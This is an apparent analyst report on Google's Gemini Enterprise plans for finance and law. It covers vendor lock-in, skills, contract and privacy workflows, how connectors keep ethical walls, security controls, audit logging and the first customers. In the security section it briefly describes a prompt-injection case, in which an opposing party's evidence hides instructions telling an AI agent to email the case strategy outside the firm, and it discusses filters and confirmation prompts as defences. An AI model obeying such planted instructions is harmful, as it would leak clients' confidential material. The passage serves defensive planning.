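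Suppliers also want to avoid becoming just data sources for someone else's product. S&P Global (2026) described data retrieval as "only the beginning" and plans to build more valuable AI products on top of it. FactSet is putting Google's Gemini models into its own Workstation, so a customer could use Google's AI with FactSet's data without buying the finance plan.

### Google's "no lock-in" claim

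Google Cloud advertises a "future-proof ecosystem with no lock-in" on the finance plan's product page. Kurian also promised a platform that doesn't tie customers to one model or ecosystem.

The claim is strongest for data. A bank that leaves Google keeps its contracts with FactSet and MSCI, and can access the same data from another AI platform that supports MCP if its licence allows it.

However, the bank would have to redo most of the connection setup on a rival platform. For a custom MCP server, Google Cloud's *Set up your custom MCP server data store* requires an administrator to register Gemini Enterprise with the sign-in system and, if the server is on a private network, to configure a gateway and firewall. FactSet might also have to approve the bank's users again, since Unique AI submits its customers' users to FactSet under a programme specific to Unique AI's platform. Google says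 its engineers deploy and configure the finance plan's connectors. This makes it easier to start, but the bank's staff may not learn to do the work themselves.

Techzine's *"MCP is just an API," and that is precisely the problem* makes a broader objection, that someone still has to build each link even with an open standard. An old loan system with no MCP server can't answer an agent's requests until somebody builds one. This is a real expense, but it comes mostly from adopting AI agents in general. Once a bank has built the server, it can use it with Google's competitors too.

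Skills should be fairly easy to move because they consist mainly of written instructions. Guidepoint publishes a downloadable skill for searching its interview transcripts, and Perplexity tells its users how to install it. A bank could probably move the skills it wrote itself, but Google doesn't say whether customers can keep copies of the 50 or more that come with the plan. The bank would also need to test any skill it moved, since another model might follow the same instructions differently.

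The Financial Research agent is the hardest part to replace. Google built it and runs it, so a bank that leaves loses the agent, including its confidence scores and its way of recording methods. Any onboarding or lending software that calls the agent would need a substitute, which the bank would have to test before relying on it. "No lock-in" is close to true for a bank that uses the plan mainly to look up data, but misleading for one that has built its daily work around Google's agent. Such a bank could make leaving easier by keeping its own copies of its skills, its test questions, and any data snapshots its licences allow it to store.

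## Skills and workflows in the legal plan

The legal plan has no central agent like the finance plan's, so it relies more on its skills. Because the plan is a plugin, lawyers use the skills in the same Gemini app as their colleagues in accounts. According to Google Cloud's page for the plan, the IT department manages the skills with the same sign-in rules, audit logs and policies as the rest of Gemini. This is convenient for a firm that already has Gemini, but any other firm has to adopt the whole platform to get the legal plan.

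### From a firm's rules to a skill

Many firms and companies keep a playbook, a written record of the contract terms they want and the fallbacks they will accept. A skill lets the assistant apply the same playbook to every contract.

According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*, a skill is a small package of files. The only required file contains a name, a description and up to 500,000 characters of instructions in ordinary language. The firm can add reference documents such as the playbook, templates such as its standard contracts, and short programs for steps that must produce the same result every time.

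The assistant uses a skill's description to decide whether the skill fits a request. A lawyer can also pick a skill by typing "/" or "@" and its name. But if she uploads a contract and only asks whether it looks all right, a skill with a vague description may not run. She would then get a general opinion instead of a comparison with the firm's playbook, and she might not notice the difference.

On 13 August 2026, twelve days before the legal plan's launch, Google Cloud dropped the approved list and let customers in general write and share their own skills. Administrators have to turn the feature on, and Google Cloud's *Manage skills* explains how they can require their approval before an employee shares a skill. A law firm would probably want this, since one partner's mistaken rule could otherwise spread to every contract the firm reviews. Since 12 November, owners have also been able to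 view and restore earlier versions of a skill, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Updates & Release Notes*. This would help a firm work out which rules applied when the assistant reviewed a particular contract.

A model doesn't always follow written instructions, whether they come from a skill or from the user. Two of Google's general examples for legal work contain small lapses of this kind. In Google Cloud's *Summarize a legal document*, the user tells the assistant to give a section number for every statement, but the sample answer warns without one that a renewal deadline is the "most likely to be missed". In Google Cloud's *Draft legal correspondence*, the user tells the assistant not to describe the other side's likely behaviour, but the sample answer mentions an argument that the other side "may" make. Both remarks are helpful, but if a rule is important to a firm, a person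 or a program should check that the assistant followed it.

It is also unclear where skills work. Google Cloud advertised "skills for legal agents" at launch, but its documentation lists a limitation: "Skills are not available for use with agents." Google is probably using "agent" in two senses. The Gemini assistant is an agent in the broad sense, and the limitation probably covers the separate agents that customers and partners build. If so, a firm's playbook skill would guide the assistant but not Clause Guard, a Deloitte agent for marking up contracts. *Google Cloud Extends Industry AI Push With Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (Smith, 2026) lists Clause Guard among the partner agents.

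### Three lists of skills

On launch day, Google gave different lists of the legal skills in the press release, on the product page and in Kurian's blog post *Introducing Gemini Enterprise for Legal* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *Google's legal AI launch is narrower than its connector roster suggests* points out this discrepancy.

| Skill | Press release | Blog post | Product page |
|---|---|---|---|
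| Tracking new regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answering personal-data requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contract lifecycle management | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contract review and redlining | No | Yes | No |
| Playbook creation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legal research | No | Yes | No |
| Brief drafting | Yes | No | No |
| Citation verification | Yes | No | No |
| Litigation workflows | No | No | Yes |

Only tracking regulation and answering personal-data requests appear in all three. Contract work arguably does too, since contract lifecycle management runs from drafting to renewal and would normally include review and redlining (marking proposed changes in the text).

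The differences may not mean much, because Google offered the lists as examples and "litigation workflows" could include both brief drafting and citation verification. But a firm that wants a particular skill can't tell from the lists whether it is available. This matters most for citation verification, because courts have punished lawyers for citing invented cases and Google named the skill only in the press release.

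Google doesn't seem to have published a full catalogue since. On 3 December its legal page had two different selections, one ending in "and more", and Google Cloud's main Gemini page has another, which includes drafting non-disclosure agreements. The platform's release notes for 1 August to 22 October have no entry for the legal plan or its skills. Customers can browse Google's built-in skills inside the app, so a firm in the preview should be able to see what it has now. For anything else, ComplexDiscovery advises asking Google which skills are already on and which it only plans to add.

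### How much Google leaves to the lawyer

Google also advertises six workflows, which are whole processes that may combine skills, connectors and agents. It has described the lawyer's role in them in different ways. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, Google said the plan's agents can handle specialized legal and administrative work "without significant human oversight". Kurian promised "agents that complete work rather than return suggestions". On its legal page, however, Google offers to "suggest redlines" and leaves expert review to attorneys.

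The press release is different again, and its wording varies by workflow:

| Workflow | Google's wording on the lawyer's part |
|---|---|
| Contract review | Attorneys focus on "strategic negotiation and high-value judgment" |
| Playbooks from old agreements | None |
| Tracking new regulation | Policy drafts are for "immediate practitioner review" |
| Personal-data requests | None |
| Non-disclosure agreements | "Minimal review overhead" |
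| Motion to seal | "Rapid practitioner confirmation" |

Some of this is consistent if "oversight" means supervision while the agent works. An agent could spend ten minutes comparing a contract with a playbook unsupervised, and a lawyer could then review the result. The phrase is also Reuters' paraphrase and isn't in the press release, so it may be stronger than Google meant.

The release mentions no review for playbooks and personal-data requests, so a firm would have to add its own checkpoints there. The platform seems to allow this, since Google Cloud says customers can build workflows that mix automated and human steps. Google hasn't said whether its six legal workflows stop and wait for a lawyer's approval.

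### Reviewing a contract

In this workflow, the agent reads a contract from the other side and compares its terms with the playbook. It then lists the risky clauses, suggests changes and sends the contract to whoever has to approve it.

Take a software company that charges a customer $50,000 a month. Its playbook covers the liability cap, which is the most the company would have to pay if it broke the contract. The company prefers a cap of 12 months' fees and accepts 24:

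12 × $50,000 = $600,000

24 × $50,000 = $1,200,000

The customer sends its own draft, which has no cap on the company's liability. If a software failure cost the customer $5 million, the company might owe all of it.

The agent should flag the missing cap as a high risk. An agent that goes through the draft clause by clause could miss it, because there is no cap clause to compare with the playbook. The skill therefore needs an instruction to look for missing terms. Google's sample instructions for summarizing a contract include one, and the sample answer adds that the missing terms may be in a separate document. The agent should likewise check the exhibits and report any document that the draft mentions but the company doesn't have.

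Next, the agent should propose a clause, preferably from the company's own template. It might read, "Neither party will owe the other more than the fees payable for the 12 months before the claim." The agent should put only the 12-month cap in the marked-up draft and mention the 24-month fallback in a private note to the lawyer. If the fallback appeared in a comment on the draft, the customer would see it and have no reason to accept the 12-month cap.

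The lawyer decides the rest. She might offer 24 months straight away to a valued customer who needs to sign this week, or accept a higher cap in return for a higher price. She has to decide which kinds of harm to leave outside the cap, and the law may not allow a cap on some of them. She should also notice that if something goes wrong after two months, the proposed wording would set the cap at $100,000, the fees paid so far, instead of the playbook's $600,000. The customer would probably object.

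The customer's reply might then be one of these:

| Reply | Most the company could owe | What the agent should do | What the lawyer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months' fees | $900,000 | Report that it is within the accepted range | Whether to accept it or push for 12 |
| 36 months' fees | $1,800,000 | Flag it and send it to the approver | Whether the deal justifies an exception |
| 12 months' fees, except for lost data | No limit if data is lost | Flag the exception, although the number matches | Whether to refuse it or offer a separate cap for lost data |

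The reply with the exception is the most dangerous because an agent that compared only the numbers would report that the customer had accepted the company's preferred position. But the cap wouldn't apply to lost data, which may be the most likely way for a software company to cause a very large loss.

The agent also shouldn't settle contradictions within a contract. In Google's sample, the main agreement limits yearly price increases to 5%, but an exhibit ties prices to the supplier's current price list. The sample answer quotes both terms and leaves the conflict to an attorney.

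### Turning old agreements into a playbook

A company without a playbook can ask the agent to write one from its signed contracts. The agent finds the clauses on each subject, groups them and works out the usual position and the fallbacks, which Google says happens "instantly".

For example, the software company might have 100 signed contracts, 55 with a cap of 12 months' fees, 30 with a cap of 24 months' fees, and 15 with no cap. The agent could reasonably conclude that the company prefers 12 months and accepts 24. But it might also list "no cap" as a last resort, even if all 15 uncapped contracts came from one large customer that refuses caps, or from years when the company had no lawyer.

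Signed contracts also record only the final terms of a negotiation. If the company usually opened at 6 months and then conceded, its real preference is 6 months, and the agent could learn that only from earlier drafts. Deals that collapsed over liability aren't among the signed contracts.

A lawyer should therefore approve every position before anyone uses the playbook. Ideally the agent would list the contracts behind each position, so the lawyer could open the unusual contracts and ask colleagues why the company agreed to them. This review deserves more time than that of any single contract, because a mistake in the playbook will affect every contract the company later checks against it.

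### Tracking new regulation

In what Google calls "regulatory horizon scanning", the agent monitors new legislation, court dockets and regulators, and compares any relevant change with the company's policies. If it finds a gap, it drafts a revised policy for a lawyer to review.

For example, a company's policy might give staff 72 hours to report a data breach, and a new rule might allow only 24. The agent should quote both and draft the policy change. The lawyer then has to work out whether the rule applies to this company, whether it is already law or only a proposal, and when the company must comply. If she gets any of these wrong, the company could rewrite its policy unnecessarily or miss the deadline.

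However, she can review only what the agent reports. If it misses a rule, she receives nothing, just as she would in a week with no new rules. The company could measure how often this happens by running the agent on last year's announcements. If its lawyers know of 40 changes that mattered and the agent finds 34, they should keep their other sources for now.

### Answering requests for personal data

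Many privacy laws let people ask an organization for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Lawyers call this a data subject access request, or DSAR. The data may be in emails, personnel files and support tickets, and the organization usually has to reply by a deadline. Google says the legal plan can compile the data from many systems "in seconds".

Besides searching, the organization has to confirm who is asking and remove anything that person has no right to see before sending the results. Google's description of the workflow doesn't mention either step.

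Suppose Maria Lopez asks her former employer for her data, and the agent finds 400 documents with her name in them. They include an email from her manager comparing her sick leave with her colleague Tom's, a spreadsheet of her team's salaries, and a complaint from a customer with the same name. If the company sends her these documents, it discloses information about Tom's health, the team's pay and a stranger's complaint.

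ComplexDiscovery warns that an agent can disclose too much as quickly as it searches, and that the reply can then itself become a privacy incident. It recommends testing whether the agent returns the right material before testing its speed. It also notes that the deadline that makes a fast agent attractive will discourage people from checking its results carefully.

The connectors' access controls don't solve this problem. They stop the agent from opening files that its user can't open, but the privacy officer handling Maria's request may be allowed to read about Tom's sick leave. The disclosure happens when the officer sends the email to Maria.

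Deleting Tom's name may not be enough either, because Maria will know who it is if the email still mentions "the other engineer on the night shift". A person has to read such documents, but the agent can sort them first. If it finds that 340 of the 400 documents concern only Maria, the reviewer can check a sample of those and read the other 60 closely.

### Drafting non-disclosure agreements

People who sign a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, promise to keep certain information secret. NDAs tend to be short and similar, so an agent should be able to draft them well. Google promises "structural fidelity validation", apparently a check that the draft's layout and clause order follow the firm's standard.

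A check like this could catch a clause in the wrong place, but not an agreement that protects the wrong party. If a client is about to show its designs to a manufacturer and the draft covers only information the manufacturer gives the client, the designs would have no protection even if the layout were perfect. "Minimal review overhead" may be fair for the formatting, but a lawyer still needs to read the terms.

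Google is more careful in *Use case*, Google Cloud's general guidance on first drafts of routine legal documents. In its example, a letter demanding that a shop stop using a name, the assistant may use only facts the lawyer provides. It puts a placeholder in capital letters wherever it would have to guess. After the letter, it lists the missing facts and the decisions that need an attorney, including whether to send the letter, since sending it might provoke a lawsuit.

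An NDA skill could work the same way, with placeholders for the parties, the purpose, the duration and the governing law. Placeholders are much safer than plausible guesses, because a lawyer is much more likely to notice "[DURATION]" than "three years" when the client had agreed to five.

### Preparing a motion to seal

Court filings are usually public. To keep something in them confidential, such as a trade secret, a party can file a motion to seal, which asks the court for permission. The party often has to prepare a redacted version for the public too. In Google's workflow, the agent finds sensitive terms and personal details and proposes redactions, which a lawyer confirms.

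The lawyer has to confirm the agent's proposed redactions and also look for any it missed. If the agent proposes 300 redactions and she spends five seconds on each, she will confirm them all in 25 minutes. But to find the names and figures that the agent missed, she has to read the text it left unmarked, which takes much longer than the "rapid" confirmation that Google describes. Finding them is also more important, because nobody can reliably make a secret confidential again after the public has seen it.

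Redacting too much causes a different problem, since a court may refuse a redaction request that is broader than necessary. An agent can recognize a price in a contract, but whether a three-year-old price is still sensitive enough to hide from the public is a legal judgment that the lawyer may have to defend to a judge.

ComplexDiscovery suggests that firms specify in writing which attorney approves the redactions and what counts as a sufficient review. A sensible review would include reading the whole document and then testing the finished file, because a black box over a name sometimes leaves text underneath that anyone can copy.

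## How the plans reach and protect confidential files

Redaction keeps secrets from the public, but a law firm also has to keep some files from its own lawyers. Suppose it advises two companies that want to buy the same factory. If both clients consent, the firm gives each one a separate team and puts an ethical wall between the teams, a barrier that keeps people on one matter (a case or deal) from seeing the files of a conflicting one. Banks have similar barriers between staff who advise on takeovers and staff who trade shares.

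Google Cloud says the legal plan's connectors inherit the permissions a firm has already set for each matter, "so ethical walls hold automatically". The claim is fair for a new search in a well-kept document system, but too strong for copies, old answers and logs.

### One question, two answers

Say Ana works for the first bidder and Ben for the second. The firm's document system holds two valuations of the factory, one for $80 million in Ana's client's files and one for $95 million in Ben's client's files. Both lawyers ask Gemini what the factory is worth to their client.

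1. Ana has already signed in to the document system, as the trader did with FactSet, so Gemini sends her search with her own token.
2. The document system looks up Ana's rights and searches only the files she can open.
3. It returns her client's valuation, and Gemini answers $80 million.

Ben's request goes through the same steps with his own token, and the answer he gets is $95 million. Ana doesn't learn how high the rival bidder might go.

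This is a good design because Gemini never receives Ben's valuation while it is answering Ana, so it can't reveal it by mistake. Giving Gemini every file and telling it not to discuss Ben's client with Ana would be riskier, because models don't always follow instructions.

The legal plan has connectors to two widely used document systems, iManage and NetDocuments. Both connectors were in preview on 20 August 2026, and Google Cloud listed both as generally available by 5 December. The NetDocuments connector's technical name, "netdocuments_us_vault", suggests that it may serve only files stored in the United States. A firm with files elsewhere should ask whether the connector can reach them.

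The search runs inside NetDocuments, but the text of the valuation still has to reach Gemini for Gemini to answer. NetDocuments advertises the link as "No exports. No copying into a separate tool." Its promise that no data leaves "a governed environment" is true only if that environment includes the firm's part of Google Cloud. The finance plan also has to send text to Gemini, though Google Cloud describes its searches as running in place "without copying data".

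### What the wall depends on

A document system can enforce only the permissions people have set. If an assistant saved the $80 million valuation in a folder open to the whole firm, Ben could always have opened it, but he probably wouldn't have found it. Once Gemini is connected, an innocent question about the factory could bring it up in seconds. A firm should therefore check for folders like this before it connects Gemini.

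The wall also has to exist in every connected system. Gemini can search Microsoft 365 as well as the document system, and a copy of the valuation may be on a SharePoint site that more people can open. Ben would then get the file even though each connector applied the access rights in its own system.

Access to files also depends on whose credentials the connector presents. Thomson Reuters describes two arrangements in its instructions for HighQ, which law firms use to share files with colleagues and clients. In Gemini, each person signs in to HighQ separately. In Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, the whole application shares one sign-in, so HighQ can't distinguish between users. Thomson Reuters warns that this "does not provide per-user permissions".

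A firm could make the same mistake on Google's platform if it connects its own systems. Google Cloud lets an administrator who adds a custom MCP server choose either OAuth sign-in or no authentication. If the server runs on Cloud Run, Google's service for hosting software, and requires authentication, Gemini sends two credentials, one for itself and one for the user. A badly built server might check only the first, which shows that the request came from the firm's Gemini but not which lawyer made it.

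Google Cloud distinguishes connectors that search a system in place from connectors that copy its data into an index. With a copy, the source system no longer checks each request, so the index needs its own record of who may see what. If a firm set up an information barrier at noon, the index might not reflect it until the next update. The MCP connectors avoid this problem because they query the source system each time. Google Cloud says some of its own database products gained the same kind of search in preview in October, using each person's credentials.

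Even when Gemini Enterprise searches files in place, its answer stays in the user's chat history. Suppose Ben asks about Ana's client on Friday, and the firm discovers the conflict and puts up the wall on Monday. The document system will block Ben's next request, but it can't remove Friday's answer.

People can also accidentally share files across the wall. Since September, Gemini Enterprise users have been able to create projects, upload files to them and work on them with a team. If Ana downloads the valuation and adds it to a project, the people in the project can use it regardless of their permissions in the document system. The same could happen if a lawyer adds a client's contract to a skill's reference files and shares the skill with the firm. When a firm puts up a wall, it should check chats, projects and skills as well as the document system.

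### Four legal connectors

Google named 11 legal connectors at launch, and the list has changed since. A copy of the launch release on the website of the law firm Weil includes LexisNexis, a large legal research company. By December, Google's legal page listed Legora, a legal AI company, but not LexisNexis. Google's documentation listed Legora as a preview and also omitted LexisNexis.

Four of the original connectors show how much access can vary. The last column gives the latest status on Google's or the supplier's pages, from late November or early December.

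| Connector | What Gemini can reach | Sign-in and log | At launch | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity | Clients, matters, workspaces, access rights, usage figures | User's own account; Relativity's audit log | Available | Generally available |
| Everlaw | Evidence documents and data about them | User's own permissions; Everlaw's audit trail | Private beta | Generally available |
| Thomson Reuters HighQ | Files, data tables and matter records, read-only | User's own account; HighQ's audit log | Announced | Private connector, public listing planned |
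| CourtListener | Court opinions, federal filings, oral arguments | Not described at launch | Available | Generally available |

ComplexDiscovery complained at launch that Google hadn't published a map of how each connector authenticates its users. The suppliers' pages now provide most of this information, as the third column shows, but a firm still has to compile it.

#### Relativity

RelativityOne is a platform for storing and reviewing the evidence in lawsuits and investigations. According to Wehbi's *Making Administration Conversational with the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the connector lets Gemini set up clients, matters and workspaces, manage groups and permissions, and report on access and usage. It doesn't let Gemini review the evidence; document analysis stays in aiR, Relativity's own AI. Wehbi expects the connector's scope to grow.

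When the connector launched, Relativity's president said that users' sensitive data never leaves the platform (Relativity, 2026). This seems right for the evidence, but the administrative reports can be sensitive too. An administrator can ask Gemini for everyone who has access to a client's workspaces, and the answer might include the secret name of a workspace for an investigation that the client hasn't disclosed.

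The connector can also change permissions, so a mistake could breach an ethical wall. For example, an administrator might ask Gemini to give "the factory team" access to a workspace when two groups at the firm have that phrase in their names. If Gemini picks the wrong one, Ben's team gets access to Ana's evidence. Relativity's *The Model Context Protocol* says that Relativity Audit records every action under the name of the user who connected. That record would help the firm find out what happened, but only after Ben's team had access.

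Firms can reduce this risk by leaving off the connector tools that change access, although Relativity's *Google Gemini*, a setup guide from September, tells administrators to enable all of the connector's tools. The guide connects RelativityOne through a custom MCP server, and for these servers Gemini also prompts the user to confirm each action unless the server's owner has labelled the tool as read-only. The confirmation is useful only if the administrator reads which group it names.

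In August, Relativity and Google both presented the connector as part of the legal plan, but the setup in the September guide used Google's general option for custom servers. Google's connector list now has a separate entry for Relativity. A firm still has to ask Relativity's support team to add the feature to its account.

#### Everlaw

Everlaw is also an evidence platform, but its connector gives Gemini access to the documents themselves. Sullivan's *Introducing Everlaw’s Google Gemini Enterprise MCP Integration* describes a lawyer preparing for a deposition, in which lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. The lawyer could ask Gemini to take the documents from an Everlaw binder, filter them by date and the person who held them, and write a chronology. The answer links to the original documents.

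This is far more useful to a litigator than a report on workspaces, but it also sends much more confidential text to Gemini. Everlaw's chief technology officer said in Google Cloud's launch announcement (2026) that the user's own permissions govern access "in real time". If the firm removes a lawyer from a case at noon, her request at one o'clock should fail, but the chronology she made that morning would still exist in Gemini.

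Few firms could use the connector at first. It was announced as a private beta, with access promised soon for all joint customers, although Sullivan called it "released today". Everlaw wasn't on Google's list on 20 August but was listed as generally available by 5 December, so Google seems to have kept the promise within about three months.

#### Thomson Reuters HighQ

ComplexDiscovery found that Google's Thomson Reuters connector links to HighQ and that none of Google's launch descriptions mentioned Westlaw. A lawyer who saw Thomson Reuters on Google's list might expect to search Westlaw, since the company owns it and it is one of the main databases for legal research.

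Thomson Reuters gives the HighQ connector 16 read-only tools for tasks such as reading documents, filtering tables and looking up who has access to what. Because they are read-only, these tools can't grant access to the wrong group. System administrators get separate audit tools that cover the firm's whole HighQ system.

Because the plans work across every site a user can open, one answer can mix different clients' information. A partner with 40 clients might ask for "the latest budget" and get figures from two of them. No permission check would fail, because she has the right to see both, but if she forwarded the answer to one client, she would disclose the other's budget. Naming the site in the request and reading the sources before sending anything on is safer.

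HighQ has the most limited availability of the four. It requires a Premium licence and works only for customers whose HighQ system has moved to Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In late November, Thomson Reuters described the Gemini version as a private marketplace connector and planned a public listing for a later release, while the public connectors for Claude and ChatGPT were already available. Google's connector list didn't include HighQ or any other Thomson Reuters product on 5 December.

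#### CourtListener

In *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*, Whiston (2026) says the CourtListener connector covers case law, federal court filings, oral argument transcripts and the citations between cases. A lawyer could ask for every "circuit split" (a disagreement between federal appeals courts) on a legal question, or set an alert for new cases that cite a particular decision.

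An ethical wall matters little here because the records are public, but the searches can still be confidential. If a lawyer at a firm known to represent one airline suddenly searches for airline bankruptcy cases, or sets up a standing alert for them, that is a clue about the client. Free Law Project may well handle such searches carefully, but a firm should find out what data the connector sends and how long the project keeps it.

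### Security controls in both plans

Inherited permissions control which files a person can access. Both plans also get other controls from Gemini Enterprise, which cover where the data goes, who holds its encryption keys and what records are kept.

VPC Service Controls let a firm set a boundary around its part of Google Cloud. According to Google Cloud's *Secure your app with VPC Service Controls*, this blocks access to the Gemini Enterprise interface except where the firm's rules allow it. If those rules allow access only from the office network, a thief with a stolen password would also need to be on that network.

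The boundary also blocks actions such as sending an email or creating a ticket until the firm asks Google to approve each service. The firm also has to delete and recreate any existing data stores, so it is much easier to set up the boundary before connecting anything.

Some requests have to send data to outside services, although Google promises on both product pages that client data stays "strictly within your private cloud perimeter". MSCI needs a trader's list of bonds to calculate their risk, and CourtListener needs a lawyer's search terms. For custom MCP servers, Google limits outgoing data through policy settings rather than by controlling the traffic as it flows. Google Cloud's *Overview of managed policy constraints* explains that administrators can restrict which outside domains people may use when they add a data store. This stops an employee from connecting an unapproved server,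 but not from sending the wrong file to an approved one.

**Encryption keys.** Google encrypts stored data, and a firm can choose to control the key. If the firm withdraws the key, the data becomes unreadable. Since 14 September, Gemini Enterprise has re-encrypted data automatically when a firm switches to a new version of its key. The key normally sits in Google's key service. A firm needs Google's approval to keep it in an outside system, according to Google Cloud's *Compliance certifications and security controls*. Encryption wouldn't have stopped Ben from finding the valuation in an open folder, because Gemini decrypts files for anyone with the right to read them.

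**Data location.** A firm may have promised a client that its files will stay in one country or region. Google offers the United States and the European Union, plus a few individual countries for some models. The firm has to check both where Google stores a file and where a model processes it, because the two can differ. If a model isn't available in a country, an administrator can often turn it on anyway after accepting a warning that requests will go to a global service without regional guarantees, which could break the firm's promise.

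The controls can't always be used together. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Flash with storage and processing in the United Kingdom, but its July list limits customer-controlled keys to the US and EU regions. A London firm might have to choose between keeping its data in the UK and controlling its encryption keys.

Web search is a bigger exception. According to Google's list, the network boundary, customer-controlled keys and data location controls don't apply when grounding with Google Search is on. A lawyer who asks about a secret merger while this feature is on could send the companies' names outside all three protections. The firm should probably turn it off for confidential work.

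**Filters for personal data.** A bank can use Google's Model Armor to detect and remove personal details or card numbers in real time. Since 31 August, administrators have also been able to apply content policies that stop Gemini from showing sensitive material or employees from uploading it. These controls are useful in a general office assistant, but they can interfere with the work the plans advertise. A bank can't identify a company's owners if the filter removes their names, or answer a request for personal data if the filter removes that data. Administrators can set a policy for each connector, which should help.

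Google also recommends Model Armor, a filter for malicious inputs. This matters in litigation, where much of the evidence comes from the other side. A document could contain hidden instructions for an AI agent to email the case strategy to an outside address. Inherited permissions wouldn't prevent this, because the agent would be using the lawyer's rights. The filter might catch the instructions, and a confirmation request would give the lawyer a chance to stop the email.

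On its finance page, Google advertises "cryptographically verifiable" identities for agents. These let a log record which agent handled a request and make it harder for another program to pose as that agent. They don't show whether the agent acted correctly.

**No training on customer data.** Google promises that it never uses a customer's prompts, documents or outputs to train its own models or models for other customers. Without this promise, a firm might worry that a model would reveal one client's secrets to another. Google Cloud says that Google may review conversations in the consumer version of Gemini and use them to improve its products, depending on the user's settings. The promise therefore doesn't cover a contract that a lawyer pastes into a personal account.

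Google's no-training promise covers only Google, so if a lawyer sends work to a partner's agent, the firm should check that partner's terms as well. Text that isn't used for training can still be stored in chats and logs for a long time.

### Which controls need a higher edition

Google sells Gemini Enterprise in several editions, and its list of security controls covers Standard and Plus.

| Control | Edition |
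|---|---|
| Network boundary | Standard or Plus |
| Customer-controlled encryption keys | Standard or Plus |
| Choice of data location | Standard or Plus |
| Access Transparency, a record of access by Google's own staff | Standard or Plus |
| Usage logs and tracing | Set up in the Google Cloud console, which the Business edition doesn't use |
| Filters and agent identities | No edition given on the plans' pages |
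| No training on customer data | Gemini Enterprise in general |

This matters most to small firms. The Business edition is for up to 500 users and runs as a simple web service, so a 30-lawyer firm might choose it. Google's product pages don't list a minimum edition for either plan. If the legal plan does work with Business, the firm could have the connectors without the controls Google advertises alongside them. The pay-as-you-go edition, which Google launched on 1 August, isn't on the July list either, so its customers should also ask Google whether they get the controls.

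### One interface, several logs

ComplexDiscovery objects that even when permissions are correct, one interface now connects systems that used to be separate, and no single source system's log records everything that happens there.

Suppose Ana is about to leave for a competitor. In one afternoon, she asks Gemini to summarise her client's strategy from the document system, the best evidence from Everlaw and the budget from HighQ, all of which she is allowed to open. Each system logs a small, ordinary search under her name, but not the other two searches or the summary Gemini wrote, so an investigator who looked only at Everlaw's log would see nothing strange.

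Google replies that "Governance stays in one place", so the IT department has no second system to run. This is a good reply because all three of Ana's requests pass through Gemini. Since 4 August, administrators have been able to trace a request from the user's prompt to the call to the outside system. *Google Cloud links Gemini Enterprise logs to BigQuery* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how a company can collect prompts, answers, user activity and audit records in Google's data warehouse. An analyst could then search for anyone who took material from three systems in an hour. Without Gemini, the firm would have to combine three suppliers' logs to find the same pattern, so the plan might make Ana easier to catch.

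But this works only if the firm has set up the logs. Google Cloud's *Manage observability settings* describes two settings that an administrator can turn on or off, one for tracing and one for the full text of prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Access Gemini Enterprise usage audit logs with Cloud Logging* says that with only tracing on, the log still shows which documents Gemini used and which agent handled the request, but not Ana's question or Gemini's answer. It is unclear how these settings relate to the 60-day log of prompts and responses that Google keeps for audits.

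The settings may not cover every agent either. Google says they apply to the main assistant, agents that employees build in its Workflow Builder and Deep Research agents. It doesn't mention partners' agents or the Financial Research agent. That gap is surprising in a finance plan advertised as having "complete auditability", and a bank should ask Google about it before connecting the Financial Research agent to client files.

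Google's log also covers only what happens through Gemini. If Ana opens Everlaw directly, or uses Claude to search HighQ, Google has no record of it. "One place" is therefore accurate only for a firm that uses Gemini for everything. Relativity, Everlaw and Thomson Reuters all offer connections to rival AI products, and many firms will use more than one AI product and still need the suppliers' logs.

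A complete central log creates its own confidentiality problem. If the firm records the full text of answers, the log will contain both the $80 million and $95 million valuations, and anyone who can read the whole log can see information from both sides of the wall. Google lets administrators restrict people to part of a log or hide particular fields, but the firm has to set this up. The firm would be sensible to test the setup before using it on real matters. One lawyer could ask a question that draws on three connectors, and a colleague in security could then try to reconstruct the request from the logs. The firm should also check that Ben can't reconstruct it.

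## The first banks and law firms to adopt the plans

Google named six customers at launch: Deutsche Bank and the exchange operator CME Group for the finance plan, and the law firms Weil, Cleary Gottlieb, Freshfields and Williams & Connolly for the legal plan. By early December 2026, none of them seemed to have published results from either plan, such as figures for users, hours saved, errors found or matters handled.

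Their announcements, and Google's, mix current use with planned use and help with design.

| Customer | Use of the plan | Help with design |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | Google describes it as both a current and a future user | Yes, on the Financial Research agent |
| CME Group | Google calls it a user but gives no details | Google says so but gives no details |
| Weil | Announced that it would deploy the plan; the firm is now closing | Yes, on NDA drafting and research agents |
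| Cleary Gottlieb | Announced a partnership, with no account of use | Managing partner expected to take part |
| Freshfields | Uses other Gemini tools widely; no account of using the plan | Worked with Google on earlier products |
| Williams & Connolly | Looked forward to using it | None described |

### Deutsche Bank

In its launch release, Google Cloud first lists Deutsche Bank among the institutions already using the finance plan, but later says the bank "will be deploying" it. The bank also used the future tense in its own statement that day. Both descriptions could be true if a few people were testing the agent in August while most bankers were still waiting for it.

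Deutsche Bank's help with design is better documented. The bank says it contributed banking expertise and requirements for security, auditability, access controls and data location. Other banks may benefit from these contributions because their regulators are likely to ask similar questions.

Deutsche Bank plans to start with the teams in its Corporate Bank that serve medium-sized German companies. Google says the agent will help them find out what customers need, offer products from across the bank and keep up with market developments. This use is closest to adviser insights, one of the five workflows Google advertises. A trading desk couldn't tell from even an excellent result there whether the agent can analyse a bond portfolio in under five minutes.

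Medium-sized companies may also be harder for the agent to research than large listed ones. A family-owned machine maker, for example, has no share price and holds no earnings calls, and its latest public accounts might be more than a year old. The agent would find less public information, so it would depend more on the bank's own files.

The bank is exploring other uses, including managing the risk of financial crime, forecasting, scenario analysis, and preparing pitches in its Private Bank and Investment Bank. Google and the bank give no dates for these.

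Deutsche Bank was a close partner of Google long before this launch. The two signed a cloud partnership in December 2020, and the bank's early ideas for it included loans that let companies pay for equipment as they use it, a single interface for Deutsche Bank and Postbank retail customers, and improvements to Autobahn, its electronic service for corporate and institutional clients (Deutsche Bank, 2020). The bank later used Google's Gemini models to build DB Lumina, a research assistant for its analysts. Deutsche Bank is therefore a well-informed design partner, but its history with Google makes it an atypical new customer.

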